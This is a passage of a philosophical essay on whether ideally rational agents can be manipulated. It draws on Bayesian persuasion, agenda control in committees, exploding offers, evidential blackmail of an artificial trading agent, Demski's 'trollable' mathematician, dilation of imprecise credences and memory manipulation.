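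The same thing can happen in the courtroom. Suppose a judge cares equally about both kinds of wrong verdict but is irrationally reluctant to convict, and does so only if her credence in guilt is at least 0.75. If the prosecutor knows this, the best investigation he can design implicates the 300 guilty defendants and only 100 innocent ones. She convicts 400 people, and 90 per cent of her verdicts are correct, compared with 70 per cent for the ideally rational judge.

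An ideal judge can't simply acquit at a credence of 0.6, because that would be the worse choice by her own values, and the prosecutor can rely on her not to make it. She would need a way to commit herself before he designs the investigation, such as a binding rule of evidence. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that a receiver who could fully commit in advance would promise to choose the sender's least favoured action whenever she had any doubt. The prosecutor could then do no better than to reveal everything.

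## Can timing or control of the agenda steer a rational agent?

The prosecutor steers the judge by deciding what his investigation can find. A committee chair or a salesman often can't do that, but he can decide what comes first and when the others must choose. The order makes no difference to an ideally rational agent if she sees all the evidence and all the options before she chooses. Order and timing matter when someone can make her choose before she has seen them all, or when her choice is one vote among several.

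### Why order alone does nothing

Suppose the judge's credence in guilt is 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4. The fibre match described earlier is nine times as likely if the defendant is guilty, so it multiplies those odds by 9. A neighbour also gives him an alibi, and the judge thinks such testimony is three times as likely if he is innocent, so it divides the odds by 3. If she hears about the match first, her credence rises from 0.2 to 0.69 and then falls to 0.43. If she hears the alibi first, it falls to 0.08 and then rises to 0.43. A lawyer who saves his best witness for last therefore gains nothing with her, though he might with a juror who irrationally gives extra weight to whatever she heard most recently.

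The order of comparisons can't leave an ideally rational agent with a worse option either. Her preferences are complete, meaning that she can rank any two options, and transitive, meaning that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. If somebody shows her these options two at a time and drops the one she rejects, she always ends up with A, because she chooses it whenever it appears. Order can decide between options she likes equally, as when Daphne led Gabby from A to D through a series of ties, but this leaves her no worse off.

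Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no such protection. If she compares A with B first, she keeps A, then gives it up for C. If she starts with B and C, she keeps B, then gives it up for A. Whoever sets the order can choose the result by exploiting a clear flaw in her preferences.

The judge is protected only if she hears everything before she rules. If she had to rule after hearing only one piece of evidence, she would convict on the fibre match and acquit on the alibi.

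### Stopping an inquiry at a good moment

Brocas and Carrillo (2005), in *A Theory of Influence*, study a leader whose only power is to decide when an inquiry ends. After each piece of evidence, he either collects another or stops, and when he stops, the decision-maker acts. Everything he collects becomes public immediately, so he never knows more than she does.

Suppose the prosecutor has this power. The judge's prior is 0.3, and she convicts if her credence reaches 0.5. The prosecutor has a test that gives the right answer 70 per cent of the time for guilty and innocent defendants alike, and he can repeat it as often as he likes. Each "guilty" result multiplies her odds by 7/3, and each "innocent" result divides them by 7/3. Since she starts at odds of 3 to 7, she reaches even odds as soon as "guilty" results outnumber "innocent" ones by one. The prosecutor keeps testing until that happens.

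Out of 1,000 defendants, 420 get a "guilty" result on the first test, and the prosecutor stops there. For the others, the judge's credence in guilt falls to about 0.16, and he keeps testing to try to raise it. He gets about 508 convictions if he can run up to three tests on each defendant, about 545 with up to five, and 600 with no limit. In all three scenarios, half of the people the judge convicts are innocent.

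Brocas and Carrillo derive a general formula. Suppose a credence starts at *p*, and the leader stops when it reaches either a higher value *h* or a lower value *l*. The probability that it reaches *h* first is

(*p* − *l*) / (*h* − *l*).

The formula assumes the evidence comes in steps small enough not to overshoot either value. The prosecutor never gives up on a defendant, so *l* is close to 0 and the probability is 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6. He can't do better, because the judge's expected posterior must equal her prior. A more accurate test would get her to one of the two values sooner, but would not change the probability of reaching 0.5 first.

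The prosecutor got the same 600 convictions earlier by designing the best possible inquiry and committing himself to it. Here he designs nothing, and he doesn't need to commit in advance because at every point he wants to do what the plan requires, which is to stop at 0.5 and continue below it.

The judge knows why the prosecutor stopped testing, but she learns nothing about the defendant from his decision, because he has seen only what she has seen. If a seller who might have evidence keeps quiet, a buyer can infer that he may be hiding something, but the prosecutor has nothing to hide when he stops. Brocas and Carrillo add that a decision-maker in the judge's position would never do better by refusing to look at the evidence.

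A leader may also end a discussion to protect a compromise. Suppose the chair of a hiring committee wants a candidate appointed whether or not she is good. The members will give her a permanent post if their credence that she is good reaches 0.8, a temporary post if it is at least 0.4, and nothing if it is lower. Their credence is now 0.6. If the chair values a temporary post less than half as much as a permanent one, he should keep the discussion going until the members either reach 0.8 or become almost certain that she is not good. This gives her a 75 per cent chance of the permanent post and a 25 per cent chance of nothing. If he values the temporary post more than that, he should call the vote as soon as their credence reaches 0.4 or 0.8. Her chance of the permanent post falls to 50 per cent, but she is sure to get at least the temporary one. This second kind of discussion is worthless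 by the members' own values, because on average they do no better than if they had given her the temporary post at the start.

Brocas and Carrillo suggest that governments have a similar power if they can choose the date of an election, as do newspapers when they decide whether to keep reporters in a foreign country. Three things that limited the prosecutor's design of an inquiry also limit this power: a response proportional to the decision-maker's credence, an easy way for her to investigate for herself and, according to a news release from USC, where Brocas and Carrillo work, competition between sources of information.

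### Making the choice come before the search

A seller usually can't stop a shopper from looking at rival offers, but he can penalise her for it. An exploding offer, for example, lapses unless she accepts it on the spot. *Search Deterrence* (Armstrong and Zhou, 2016) analyses this and other techniques that make it harder or more expensive to come back after looking elsewhere. The shopper in the paper's basic model is rational, so the techniques don't depend on panic or embarrassment.

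This example of how an exploding offer works comes from Armstrong and Zhou's 2013 draft, with the numbers scaled up to dollars. A seller charges $250 for a product. Its value to a shopper is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $900, and she learns that value when she visits the seller. A rival offer would give her a net gain that is also equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $900, but finding out how much would cost her $50 in time and effort.

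A shopper who values the product at $750 would gain $500 by buying it now. If the offer stays open, she should look around first, because she has a 44 per cent chance of finding something better and can otherwise return. Her expected gain is then about $539 after the cost of searching. If the offer lapses when she leaves, her expected gain from searching is only $400, the average gain of $450 from a rival offer minus the $50 search cost, so she rightly buys at once.

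In this example, about 28 per cent of shoppers buy the product whether the offer stays open or explodes. Only a fifth of these buyers buy without looking elsewhere when the offer stays open, but all of them do when it explodes. Shoppers are about 6 per cent worse off on average with the exploding offer. The seller makes no more money from it, because he loses shoppers who would have come back after a disappointing search. He does better with a discount for buying now, charging $250 today and about $359 later. About 70 per cent of his buyers then buy at once. Compared with a price that stays open, his profit is 13 per cent higher and shoppers are 2 per cent worse off.

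Some salesmen only pretend that an offer will lapse. Armstrong and Zhou quote the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who infiltrated a vacuum-cleaner company that taught trainees to claim company policy forbade a second visit. A shopper who sees through this can come back. But even if the seller has made no threat, returning reveals that she found nothing better, which gives him a reason to raise the price. Armstrong and Zhou show that if returning also takes some effort, and the seller can't commit to his later price, no shopper returns in equilibrium, just as if he had made an exploding offer.

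Theories that count pressure as manipulation need not cover the exploding offer, even though the seller makes it harder to refuse. Irving's sulk makes Tonya worse off than if he had never been involved, but the shopper can still turn the seller down and search as if she had never met him. He has only declined to hold the offer open, and sellers have no general duty to hold offers open. If he lies about when it will lapse, he deceives her, and the case for calling it manipulation is much stronger.

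### Choosing what a committee votes on

An ideally rational agent can't be led to different choices by changing the order of comparisons, but a committee of such agents can. Suppose three voters must choose between A, B and C:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | A | B | C |
| Voter 2 | B | C | A |
| Voter 3 | C | A | B |

The majority's preferences are cyclic even though each voter's are transitive. Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. The chair chooses two options for the first vote, and the winner then faces the third.

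Suppose the agenda setter pairs A with B first, and the winner then faces C. If the voters chose the option they preferred in each pair, A would beat B and then lose to C. But these voters look ahead and know one another's preferences, so they see that A would lose to C in the second vote and that B would beat C. The first vote is therefore in effect a choice between C and B. Voter 1 likes A best, but she votes for B because C is her worst outcome, and B wins.

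| First vote | Final winner if voters take each vote at face value | Final winner if voters are far-sighted |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | C | B |
| B against C | A | C |
| A against C | B | A |

The chair can therefore get whichever option he wants from either kind of voter, as long as he knows which kind he faces. The far-sighted voters make no mistake, and they may know exactly why he chose the order.

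Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, credit McKelvey (1976) with observing that when there are many possible policies, a chair can lead voters to any outcome he likes if they vote for the option they prefer each time without considering later votes. Far-sighted voters seemed to constrain him. Shepsle and Weingast showed in 1984 that with such voters, a chair who must fix his whole list of proposals in advance can reach only policies that the existing policy does not "cover". Policy A covers policy B if a majority prefers A to B and every policy that would beat A would also beat B. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* argues that this line of work considers only one type of agenda. A chair who can use every type that common parliamentary practice allows has more influence, even over strategic voters.

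Ali and colleagues let the chair choose each proposal after seeing how the last vote went. He can't bind himself to later proposals, which might have been expected to weaken him. In their example there are four policies. The existing policy is Z, and the chair prefers W to X, X to Y, and Y to Z. One set of voters who fit the example have these preferences, from best to worst:

- Voter 1: Z, W, X, Y
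- Voter 2: X, Y, Z, W
- Voter 3: Y, Z, W, X

All three voters prefer the existing policy, Z, to the chair's favourite, W. Yet if there are three rounds of voting, the chair gets W by proposing Y, then X, then W, because a majority passes each proposal.

The explanation starts with the last round, when the chair will propose the policy he likes best among those that would beat the current one. He will therefore replace Z with Y, Y with X, or X with W. In the second round, with Y in place, the voters know that if they reject X, it will replace Y in the last round, whereas if they accept X, W will replace it. Voters 1 and 3 prefer W to X, so they accept. In the first round, rejecting Y would keep Z in place and the two remaining rounds would lead to X, whereas accepting Y leads to W. Voters 1 and 3 accept Y for the same reason.

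Voters 1 and 3 would both have been happier keeping Z, and together they have enough votes to do it. But Y is voter 3's favourite, and if Z survived to the last round, the chair would propose Y and voter 3 would vote for it. She could save Z only by promising voter 1 that she would vote against Y, and when the time came she would have no reason to keep her promise. The ideal judge likewise would have gained from a binding promise to acquit in doubtful cases, but could not make one.

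Ali and colleagues call a problem "manipulable" if, for every policy except the chair's favourite, there is another that both the chair and a majority of voters strictly prefer. They prove that, given enough rounds, the chair gets his favourite policy in every equilibrium, whatever the starting point, if and only if the problem is manipulable. This condition is hard to meet when the options lie along a single line, as tax rates do. But it almost always holds in the standard model of policies that differ in three or more dimensions, and it always holds when proposals can include transfers of money.

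Suppose the chair can redistribute $900 among himself and three voters, who start with $300 each. Voters say yes when they are indifferent. With one round, he can leave two voters with $300 and take the third voter's share. With two rounds, he can take $600, because the voter who would have lost her share anyway has no reason to oppose him. With three rounds, he can take everything, because two of the voters would end up with nothing even if they rejected his first proposal, so they have no reason to block it. Ali and colleagues prove that three rounds are enough in problems of this kind under simple majority rule.

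A chair's power also depends on a deadline. Other work that Ali and colleagues discuss finds that a chair is severely constrained when voters can keep reconsidering forever. He does best with a moderate number of rounds, and he has a reason to invent a deadline if none exists.

A defender of the vulnerability claim could reply that the chair exploits a flaw in the committee, not in its members. The committee's majority preferences run in a circle, which would be irrational in a single person. This explains well why order matters to the committee when it doesn't matter to any of its members. It defends the claim less convincingly, because the chair gets his way by changing how particular people vote. Voter 3, whose own preferences aren't circular, votes for each step towards W because of what the chair will propose next. To save the claim, its defender would have to say that the chair manipulates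 the committee without manipulating any of its members.

Experiments are evidence that agendas influence groups of people, but they don't show how much of the effect would remain if everyone reasoned perfectly. The theorems answer that question for voters who know everything relevant about one another. In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, Plott and Levine (1978) examined a vote by their own large flying club on its fleet of aircraft. After running experiments, they concluded that the club's decision "cannot be dismissed as accidental". Their theory assigns probabilities to the rules that members might use to decide how to vote, so it is not a theory of ideal agents. *Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978) adds that the effect is clearly established where committee members have little chance to talk to one another, but that its wider range is unknown. In a later laboratory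 experiment, reported in *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, Fischbacher and Schudy found that chairs arranged the agenda in their own favour and that other members did little to punish them, because chairs returned favours more often than other members did.

### Announcing one's own future moves

A person can also steer someone by truthfully telling her what he will do later. Artemov and Prud'homme model this in *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026) with two players who take turns. Player A doesn't reliably know how B chooses, so she cautiously judges each move by the worst outcome it could lead to (the maximin rule). B knows that she does this.

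In a simple example, A goes left or right, and B then chooses between two outcomes. On the left A gets 0 or 2, and on the right she gets 1 or 3. She goes right because the worst case is better there. B then chooses the outcome he prefers, which gives A 3 and B 2. But if B announces beforehand that he will choose the outcome that gives her 2 if she goes left, the worst case on the left rises from 0 to 2, so she goes left. She gets 2 instead of 3, and B gets 3 instead of 2. B's announcement was true, and he would have made the same choice on the left without announcing it.

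Artemov and Prud'homme prove that this works in much longer games. If each player makes *n* choices, each between two moves, B needs at most *n* disclosures to bring about any outcome that he can reach by truthfully disclosing his moves along the path to it. With ten choices each, the game has more than a million possible endings, but B never needs to announce more than ten of his moves.

B may be able to reach far fewer endings. He can lead A along a path only if, once she knows his moves on it, staying on the path at each of her turns guarantees her strictly more than leaving it. In an example with 16 endings, worth 0 to 15 to A from left to right, only the endings worth 10, 11, 14 and 15 meet this condition. A could already guarantee herself 10 without any disclosure, so B can't use this method to push her below 10 in that game.

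Player A is not ideally rational in the sense used so far, because she ignores probabilities. But the disclosure in the simple example could also steer an agent who maximised expected utility. Suppose such an agent thinks B is equally likely to choose either outcome on the left, and has a credence of 0.4 that he would give her 3 on the right. She expects 1 from going left and 1.8 from going right, so she goes right. After B's announcement, she is certain to get 2 from going left, so she switches.

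But she should ask why he told her about only one side. If he had planned to give her 1 on the right, announcing that too would have made the left look even better. His silence is a reason to suspect that the right would have given her 3. And if she knew his preferences, she could predict both of his choices and would go right whatever he announced. In this example, an ideal agent is vulnerable only if she knows too little about B's aims to interpret what he leaves out. Artemov and Prud'homme suggest that the mechanism may extend to other decision rules but leave this for later work.

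### Manipulating people and manipulating situations

The chair changes what the votes will lead to without giving the voters a false belief or a bad argument. The political scientist William Riker called this "heresthetic" and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, described it as "structuring the world so you can win". His examples include gerrymandering and amendments designed to make a bill fail. He almost certainly regarded it as manipulation, since he titled his 1986 book *The Art of Political Manipulation*. If he is right, the voting examples refute the vulnerability claim.

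Joel Rudinow's example of a malingerer supports Riker's usage. A man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward pretends to a police officer that he is about to kill himself. The officer believes him, takes him to the hospital and asks the psychiatrist to admit him. She sees through the act and so has no false belief, but the hospital's rules force her to grant the officer's request, and she may well be right to follow them. According to the encyclopedia, it is still natural to say that the man manipulated her, though in a different way from how he manipulated the officer.

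Mills reserves the word "manipulation" for certain changes inside the target, so she would not say that he manipulated the psychiatrist. Her usage has the advantage of not covering most of economic life, as the word would if every deliberate change to a person's options counted. A shop that cuts its prices, for example, changes what its customers have reason to do, but nobody calls that manipulation.

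Riker's side therefore has to explain how the chair and the malingerer differ from the shop. A plausible answer is that they use a rule against the purpose for which other people accept it. A hospital gives weight to an officer's request so that people in danger get help quickly, and a committee lets its chair set the order of business so that the business gets done. If the chair had drawn the order of votes from a hat and happened to get the one he wanted, the voters would have voted the same way, but he would not have manipulated them. On this account, whether he manipulated them depends on how he used his position, not on how well they reasoned.

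Mills's usage also separates cases that seem alike. It rules out the chair as a manipulator because he changes the outcomes that votes lead to, but it doesn't rule out the prosecutor who stops testing at 0.5, because he influences the judge only through her beliefs. Mills would need a different reason to excuse the prosecutor, perhaps that the evidence he gives her is good.

A defender of the vulnerability claim can adopt Mills's usage and restrict the claim to the manipulation of people's minds. The voting examples would then no longer count against it, but the claim would also not cover a chair who gets three ideally rational voters to replace a policy with one that all of them like less.

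## Does the answer depend on what ideal rationality is taken to be?

An ideally rational agent, as defined so far, chooses the act with the highest expected utility. The definition doesn't say how she should calculate expected utility. The method makes no difference to the judge, whose verdict tells her nothing new about whether the defendant is guilty, but it can matter a great deal to an agent whose choice someone else has predicted. Ideally rational agents are also usually assumed to have unlimited powers of calculation, exact credences and a perfect memory. Relaxing any of these assumptions can change what a manipulator is able to do.

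### A true letter worth $100 million

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) describe an artificial agent that has grown rich on the stock market. The agent assigns a probability of 0.4 per cent to a scandal at one company that would cost it $150 million. A researcher known for honesty finds out whether there is a scandal, reads the agent's source code, and predicts perfectly whether it would pay $100 million if it received a certain letter. The researcher sends the letter only if exactly one of two things is true: there is a scandal, or the agent will pay. In the letter, the researcher explains this and asks for the money.

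Evidential decision theory weighs the possible outcomes of an act by their probabilities given that the agent performs it. It therefore considers what an act indicates as well as what it causes. Once the letter has arrived, paying indicates no scandal and a loss of $100 million, while refusing indicates a scandal and a loss of $150 million, so an evidential agent pays.

The payment does nothing to prevent a scandal. Of 1,000 agents disposed to pay, 996 have no scandal, receive the letter and lose $100 million each. The other four each lose $150 million to a scandal and receive no letter. The average loss across all 1,000 is $100.2 million. Of 1,000 agents disposed to refuse, only the four with a scandal receive the letter, and the average loss is $0.6 million.

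Causal decision theory evaluates an act only by what it brings about. If the agent's credence in a scandal is *q* after it reads the letter, it expects to lose 100 + 150*q* million dollars by paying and 150*q* million by refusing. Paying can't change whether there is a scandal, so refusing is better by $100 million whatever *q* is. An agent following a policy-based rule also refuses, but because it chooses the best overall plan for responding to whatever it might observe and then sticks to it. Here the expected loss is $100.2 million if the plan is to pay and $0.6 million if the plan is to refuse.

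*Termite dilemma*, which describes a smaller version with a $1,000 payment and a possible termite infestation, notes an objection to calling this blackmail. The researcher threatens nobody, tells no lies and hides nothing about the method. The letter is therefore a serious problem for the vulnerability claim if evidential theory is the right account of rational choice. Otherwise, the agent's way of choosing is flawed, and the case fits the claim.

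### Replies on behalf of evidential theory

The philosopher David Lewis charged in 1981 that evidential theory recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news". Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) think the letter supports this charge, but in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* they offer a case that needs no unusual predictor. Kidnappers toss a coin to decide whether to free John (heads) or torture him (tails). In each of two rounds, he sees a light that is either red or green. The probability of red is 90 per cent if the coin landed tails and 10 per cent if it landed heads. When he sees red, he can pay $1 to ensure that any later light is also red. After each round, the kidnappers erase his memory of it. He is certain that he always makes the same choice when he sees red.

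In a version where one light is bright and the other dim, John's credence in tails on seeing a dim red light is 0.9 if he doesn't pay and about 0.87 if he does, because a red light is weaker evidence of tails if he may have rigged it himself. According to evidential theory, he should pay, although the dollar only makes the light less informative.

Arif Ahmed, whose reply Isaacs and Levinstein discuss, would reserve the "ostrich" charge for a theory that told people to change their beliefs directly, for instance by taking a pill that makes everything seem fantastic. Evidential theory doesn't do that. This is a fair point about the word, but the agent would still have lost its $100 million.

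Ellery Eells defended the theory by arguing that an agent can notice, before it acts, what its beliefs and desires incline it to do. The agent then already has the information the act would have given it, so the act is not evidence of anything further. Soares and Fallenstein present their letter as a case where this defence doesn't apply. Isaacs and Levinstein say the same of John's light, where what matters is the choice he actually makes. They acknowledge that John would plausibly keep his dollar if the theory also required his choice to be "ratifiable", which roughly means that he would still endorse it once he knew he had made it. They are sceptical of this requirement, partly because it sometimes forbids every available act.

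Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, offers a more promising reply. An agent whose behavior is predicted by simulation can't know whether it is the real agent or the simulated one. Suppose the researcher simulates each of 1,000 refusing agents as it reads the letter. There are then 1,000 simulated readings and four real ones, and there is a scandal in only eight of these 1,004 cases. If each reading counts equally, an agent that refuses should expect to lose about $1.2 million, while one that pays should expect to lose about $100 million. An evidential agent will therefore refuse, provided it would care about the real agent's money even if it were the simulation. But this reply depends on the researcher using a simulation. If the researcher can instead prove from the source code that the agent would pay, the agent has no reason to think it might be simulated.

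Another reply, drawing on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, is that an agent can consistently commit in advance to an act it would not otherwise choose. An evidential agent that foresaw the letter would commit to refusing. This answers the complaint that the theory is inconsistent, but the researcher can still profit from any agent that didn't foresee the letter.

### What the other rules give up

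One reader of *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail problem* objected that attackers can single out the followers of any decision theory, so losing money to them doesn't refute the theory. Soares and Fallenstein describe such an attack on causal decision theory. A researcher has a virus that will cost both sides at least $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million within a day, and will release it only when quite sure that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, a causal agent pays because paying costs less. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus, but would not release it against an agent with a policy of refusing.

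Before the researcher reads its code, a causal agent would gladly bind itself to refuse. But if the researcher already has a copy of the original code, the agent reasons that changing itself now can't affect what the copy reveals. It may even pay up to $49 million to avoid being an agent that refuses, because it expects the virus to arrive anyway and refusing would then cost it an extra $50 million.

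Choosing by policy isn't enough to protect an agent whose original code the researcher already has. If the agent compares policies only by their causal effects, it still treats the copy's behaviour as beyond its control, and it pays. To refuse, it must also reason that the copy will make the same decision it does. An agent following functional decision theory reasons this way, by considering what would follow if its decision procedure gave a different output wherever it runs, but some philosophers think the theory's recommendations are sometimes unacceptable. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz imagines a person who can escape ruin by making a single $1 payment to a blackmailer. He thinks she should obviously pay, but under functional decision theory she should refuse. Refusing may be a good policy where blackmailers can predict their victims, but the person in Schwarz's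 example already faces a blackmailer, and it is hard to see how the policy helps her now.

These attacks support the vulnerability claim less than the letter does, because they rely on threats, which can influence even a perfect reasoner. The letter works solely because the agent follows the evidential rule.

### Leading a mathematician about with true proofs

*How to apply Rates of Incoherence to Uncertainty about Logic and Mathematics* (2019) quotes Leonard Savage's 1967 observation that demanding logical omniscience can be odd. To meet the demand, a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute it, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

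In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, Abram Demski considers a reasoner whose credences a computer could calculate. Such a reasoner cannot give every provable statement a credence of 1 and every disprovable one a credence of 0, because no algorithm can reliably tell the two kinds apart. So it begins with intermediate credences about mathematics and updates by Bayes' rule whenever someone shows it a proof. Demski proves that a person who chooses which proofs to show it can drive its credence in an undecided statement as low or as high as they like without saying anything false.

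Suppose the reasoner has a credence of 0.5 in a conjecture *x*. The manipulator, whom Demski calls the troll, looks for a provable statement *t* whose credence given *x* is at most 0.5. Such a statement must exist. If every provable statement had a credence above 0.5 given *x*, every disprovable one would have a credence below 0.5, and anyone could use the reasoner's credences to tell the two apart, which is impossible.

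The troll then proves "if *x*, then *t*", which is true because *t* is. This rules out the cases where *x* is true and *t* is false. If the reasoner's credence in *t* given *x* was exactly a half, those cases had a credence of 0.25. That leaves 0.25 for *x* and 0.5 against it, so the credence in *x* falls to a third. Each repetition at least halves the odds of *x*, and after ten the credence is below 0.001. Applying the same trick to the negation of *x* pushes the credence in *x* back up. Demski credits the initial idea for this proof to Scott Garrabrant.

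Demski compares this to a mathematician who comes to doubt the axiom of choice after learning that it implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, in which someone cuts a ball into finitely many pieces and reassembles them into two balls of the original size. The doubt seems reasonable, since a surprising consequence is some evidence against an assumption. But every conjecture has surprising consequences, and the troll shows only the ones that count against one side.

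This looks like the tobacco propagandist's method, and the natural remedy is to ask who chose the proofs. Demski reports that a colleague suggested this, but he had not found a good way to build it into the model. In *You can't beat a troll by predicting it*, he tries to generalise his theorem to block as much of this approach as possible.

Sam Eisenstat later found a prior that resists this manipulation, which Demski presents in *An Untrollable Mathematician*. The reasoner imagines that nature draws statements in sequence from a fixed probability distribution, skipping any that would contradict the earlier ones by simple propositional logic. When it sees a proof of a statement, it updates on nature having drawn that statement at that point in the sequence. If the distribution gives *x* a probability of 0.01, the reasoner's credence in *x* can't fall below 0.01 until someone settles the question,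 because nature could always draw *x* next. The probability of its negation sets a ceiling in the same way. The reasoner's credences also converge to a limit that depends only on which statements it eventually sees, not on their order.

The protection is limited because the probabilities on the list must add up to 1, so at most 100 statements can have a floor of 0.01 or more. In the comments on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* (2018), one reader points out that for any margin, however small, the probabilities of all but finitely many statements can still be pushed to within that margin of both 0 and 1. Another comment explains that the reasoner never learns that anyone is selecting the proofs. It expects the next proof to be a random draw, however one-sided the earlier ones have been.

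In a 2020 essay on filtered evidence, Demski argues that an agent with computable beliefs can't fully account for how a speaker selects what to say. Suppose a listener is certain that a speaker says only true things, but gives some credence to every computable method he might use to choose among them. She should give no credence to his asserting a statement that her axioms refute, and some credence to his asserting any other statement. No algorithm can separate the two kinds of statement in every case, so she must either make logical mistakes or rule out some methods that an honest speaker might be using.

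### When free evidence can hurt

A reasoner in this position might wonder whether it would be better off not looking at the proofs. For an agent without such limits, I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers expected utility by her own lights. He assumed that she will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best act, and that looking at the evidence doesn't change anything else she cares about. If *e* stands for the possible results and *a* for the available acts, then

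Σₑ P(*e*) × maxₐ EU(*a* | *e*) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ P(*e*) × EU(*a* | *e*).

On the left she picks the best act for each result, and on the right she picks one act for all of them. Since she could always ignore the result, the left side can't be smaller. The fibre test described earlier raises the judge's chance of a just verdict from 80 to 90 per cent. With the prosecutor's best investigation, that chance is 70 per cent, the same as if he had never investigated. So Good's theorem implies that she won't expect to lose by looking, but someone else can still take the whole benefit.

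The guarantee can fail for an evidential agent. In a problem that Isaacs and Levinstein discuss, she can take either a closed box alone or the closed box together with $1,000. The closed box holds $1 million if a reliable predictor foresaw that she would take it alone, and nothing otherwise. The experimenters will reveal what is inside unless she pays them $1. If she knew the contents, she would take both, and the predictor would probably have foreseen that and left the box empty. Under evidential theory, she should therefore pay the $1, so someone can charge her for withholding a truth.

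Imprecise credences create a different exception. Suppose a woman knows that a tossed coin is fair, but knows so little about a company that her credence in its making a profit is a range, from 0.1 to 0.9. She can bet on the coin, winning $20 on heads and losing $10 on tails, for an expected gain of $5. She is cautious, like Artemov and Prud'homme's player, and accepts a bet only if its expected value is positive at every probability in her range.

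Someone who wants her to decline now tells her truthfully whether "the coin landed heads" and "the company made a profit" have the same truth value. If they do, her credence in heads becomes the same as her credence in the profit, anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. If they don't, it becomes 1 minus that, which covers the same range. Philosophers call this widening "dilation". At 0.1 she would expect to lose $7, so she declines. The informant gets his way whatever the truth is. No informant could do this to an agent with exact credences who would otherwise have accepted. She could avoid being manipulated this way by deciding on the bet in advance and sticking to her decision, but then she would not be following her cautious rule at the moment of choice.

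Nilanjan Das's *The Value of Biased Information* describes a third exception, which arises when an agent can't always tell what her evidence is. For example, suppose the water in a tank is equally likely to be low, medium or high. If it is medium, an observer can see that it is. If it is low, she can see only that it isn't high, and if it is high, only that it isn't low. Before she looks, her credence in "medium" is a third, so she would refuse a bet that wins $30 if the level is medium and loses $20 otherwise. After she looks, her credence is either a half or 1, so she always accepts. She loses $3.33 on average, and someone can get her to take this losing bet just by inviting her to look at the tank first.

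Das's argument concerns an observer who doesn't always know exactly what she has seen, and so can't infer that the water is low when all she can see is that it isn't high. An observer who always knew what she had seen would make that inference, because she would have recognised a medium level. One who could make it but didn't would be committing something like selection neglect. Das holds that if evidence can consist of facts about the outside world, and rational agents update by conditioning on it, some inquiries will be biased in this way through no error of the observer's. The average posterior of Das's observer in "medium" is two-thirds although her prior was a third, so she has also lost the protection that kept the prosecutor from shifting the judge's average credence.

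Whether such an observer can be fully rational is controversial. Dorst (2016), in *Evidence*, argues that evidence can guide people who are rationally unsure what it supports, though such uncertainty seems to conflict with the idea that evidence should guide them.

### Tampering with what someone remembers

A sender can manipulate an agent who forgets, even if she has exact credences and knows precisely what he is doing. *Memory Manipulation* (Leung 2026) models a person who recalls each relevant memory with some probability and then applies Bayes' rule, allowing for what she may have forgotten. The sender can make favourable memories easier to recall and unfavourable ones harder, perhaps with an advertisement or a moving story. The person knows these probabilities, but not how many memories she has.

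Suppose a voter has exactly one memory that bears on whether a policy works, and she knows this. Her prior is 0.5, and the memory points the right way with probability 0.8. She normally has a 50 per cent chance of recalling it, but a politician raises that chance to 90 per cent if the memory is favourable and cuts it to 10 per cent if it is unfavourable.

| What she recalls | Her credence | Chance, normal recall | Chance, manipulated recall |
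|---|---|---|---|
| A favourable memory | 0.80 | 25% | 45% |
| An unfavourable memory | 0.20 | 25% | 5% |
| Nothing | 0.50 normally, 0.26 if manipulated | 50% | 50% |

If nothing comes to mind, she reasons that a favourable memory probably would have and becomes more doubtful. Her average credence is 0.5 either way. If she supports policies at a credence of 0.6 or more, the politician raises his chance of getting her support from 25 to 45 per cent. If she needs a credence of only 0.5, he lowers it from 75 to 45 per cent.

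Leung also shows that a person with many memories can become almost certain of something false. Suppose the number of relevant memories people have follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of ten, and the policy doesn't work. With the recall rates in the table, a voter with 100 memories will recall about 18 favourable and 8 unfavourable ones. Each of the ten extra favourable memories multiplies the odds that the policy works by 4, so together they multiply the odds by about a million. Her correction for what she may have forgotten divides the odds by only about 120.

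With these numbers, this result would hardly ever happen. A person needs about 35 memories before the biased evidence typically outweighs her correction, and fewer than one person in a billion would have that many. Since the average posterior can't change, any such success must be offset by failures among people who remember less. Leung notes that the result may also fail if the number of memories varies more widely, because each memory a person recalls then suggests that she has forgotten more.

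The model bears more directly on persuasion when a politician must choose between showing a voter evidence and tampering with her recall. In Leung's game, he has one piece of verifiable evidence and can either disclose it or withhold it and manipulate her recall. She sees which he does. If she will support him only at a very high credence, he discloses strong evidence but manipulates her recall when his evidence is weak. If she demands still more certainty, he manipulates her recall however strong his evidence is.

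A seller who could prove the quality of his goods had to do so because buyers took silence as bad news. The voter also treats the politician's silence as bad news, but the limited strength of his evidence limits both how much silence counts against him and how much he gains by disclosing. The voter needs many favourable memories to reach a very high credence, and the advantage of making them easier to recall grows as she demands more certainty. In this model, a stricter standard of proof therefore leads the politician to disclose less evidence, whereas it made the prosecutor's investigation more informative.

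### Is every limit a flaw?

A defender of the vulnerability claim can say that all these agents fall short of ideal rationality, which is true by definition of an agent who forgets or can't compute everything. But if that counts as a flaw, every finite reasoner has a flaw that no training could remove. The claim would then be true of any manipulation of an actual person, but it would no longer suggest that the person had reasoned worse than she could have. Isaacs and Levinstein deny that memory loss is a rational failing at all. For those who disagree, they replace John's two rounds with twins who are sure to choose alike, and the problem remains.

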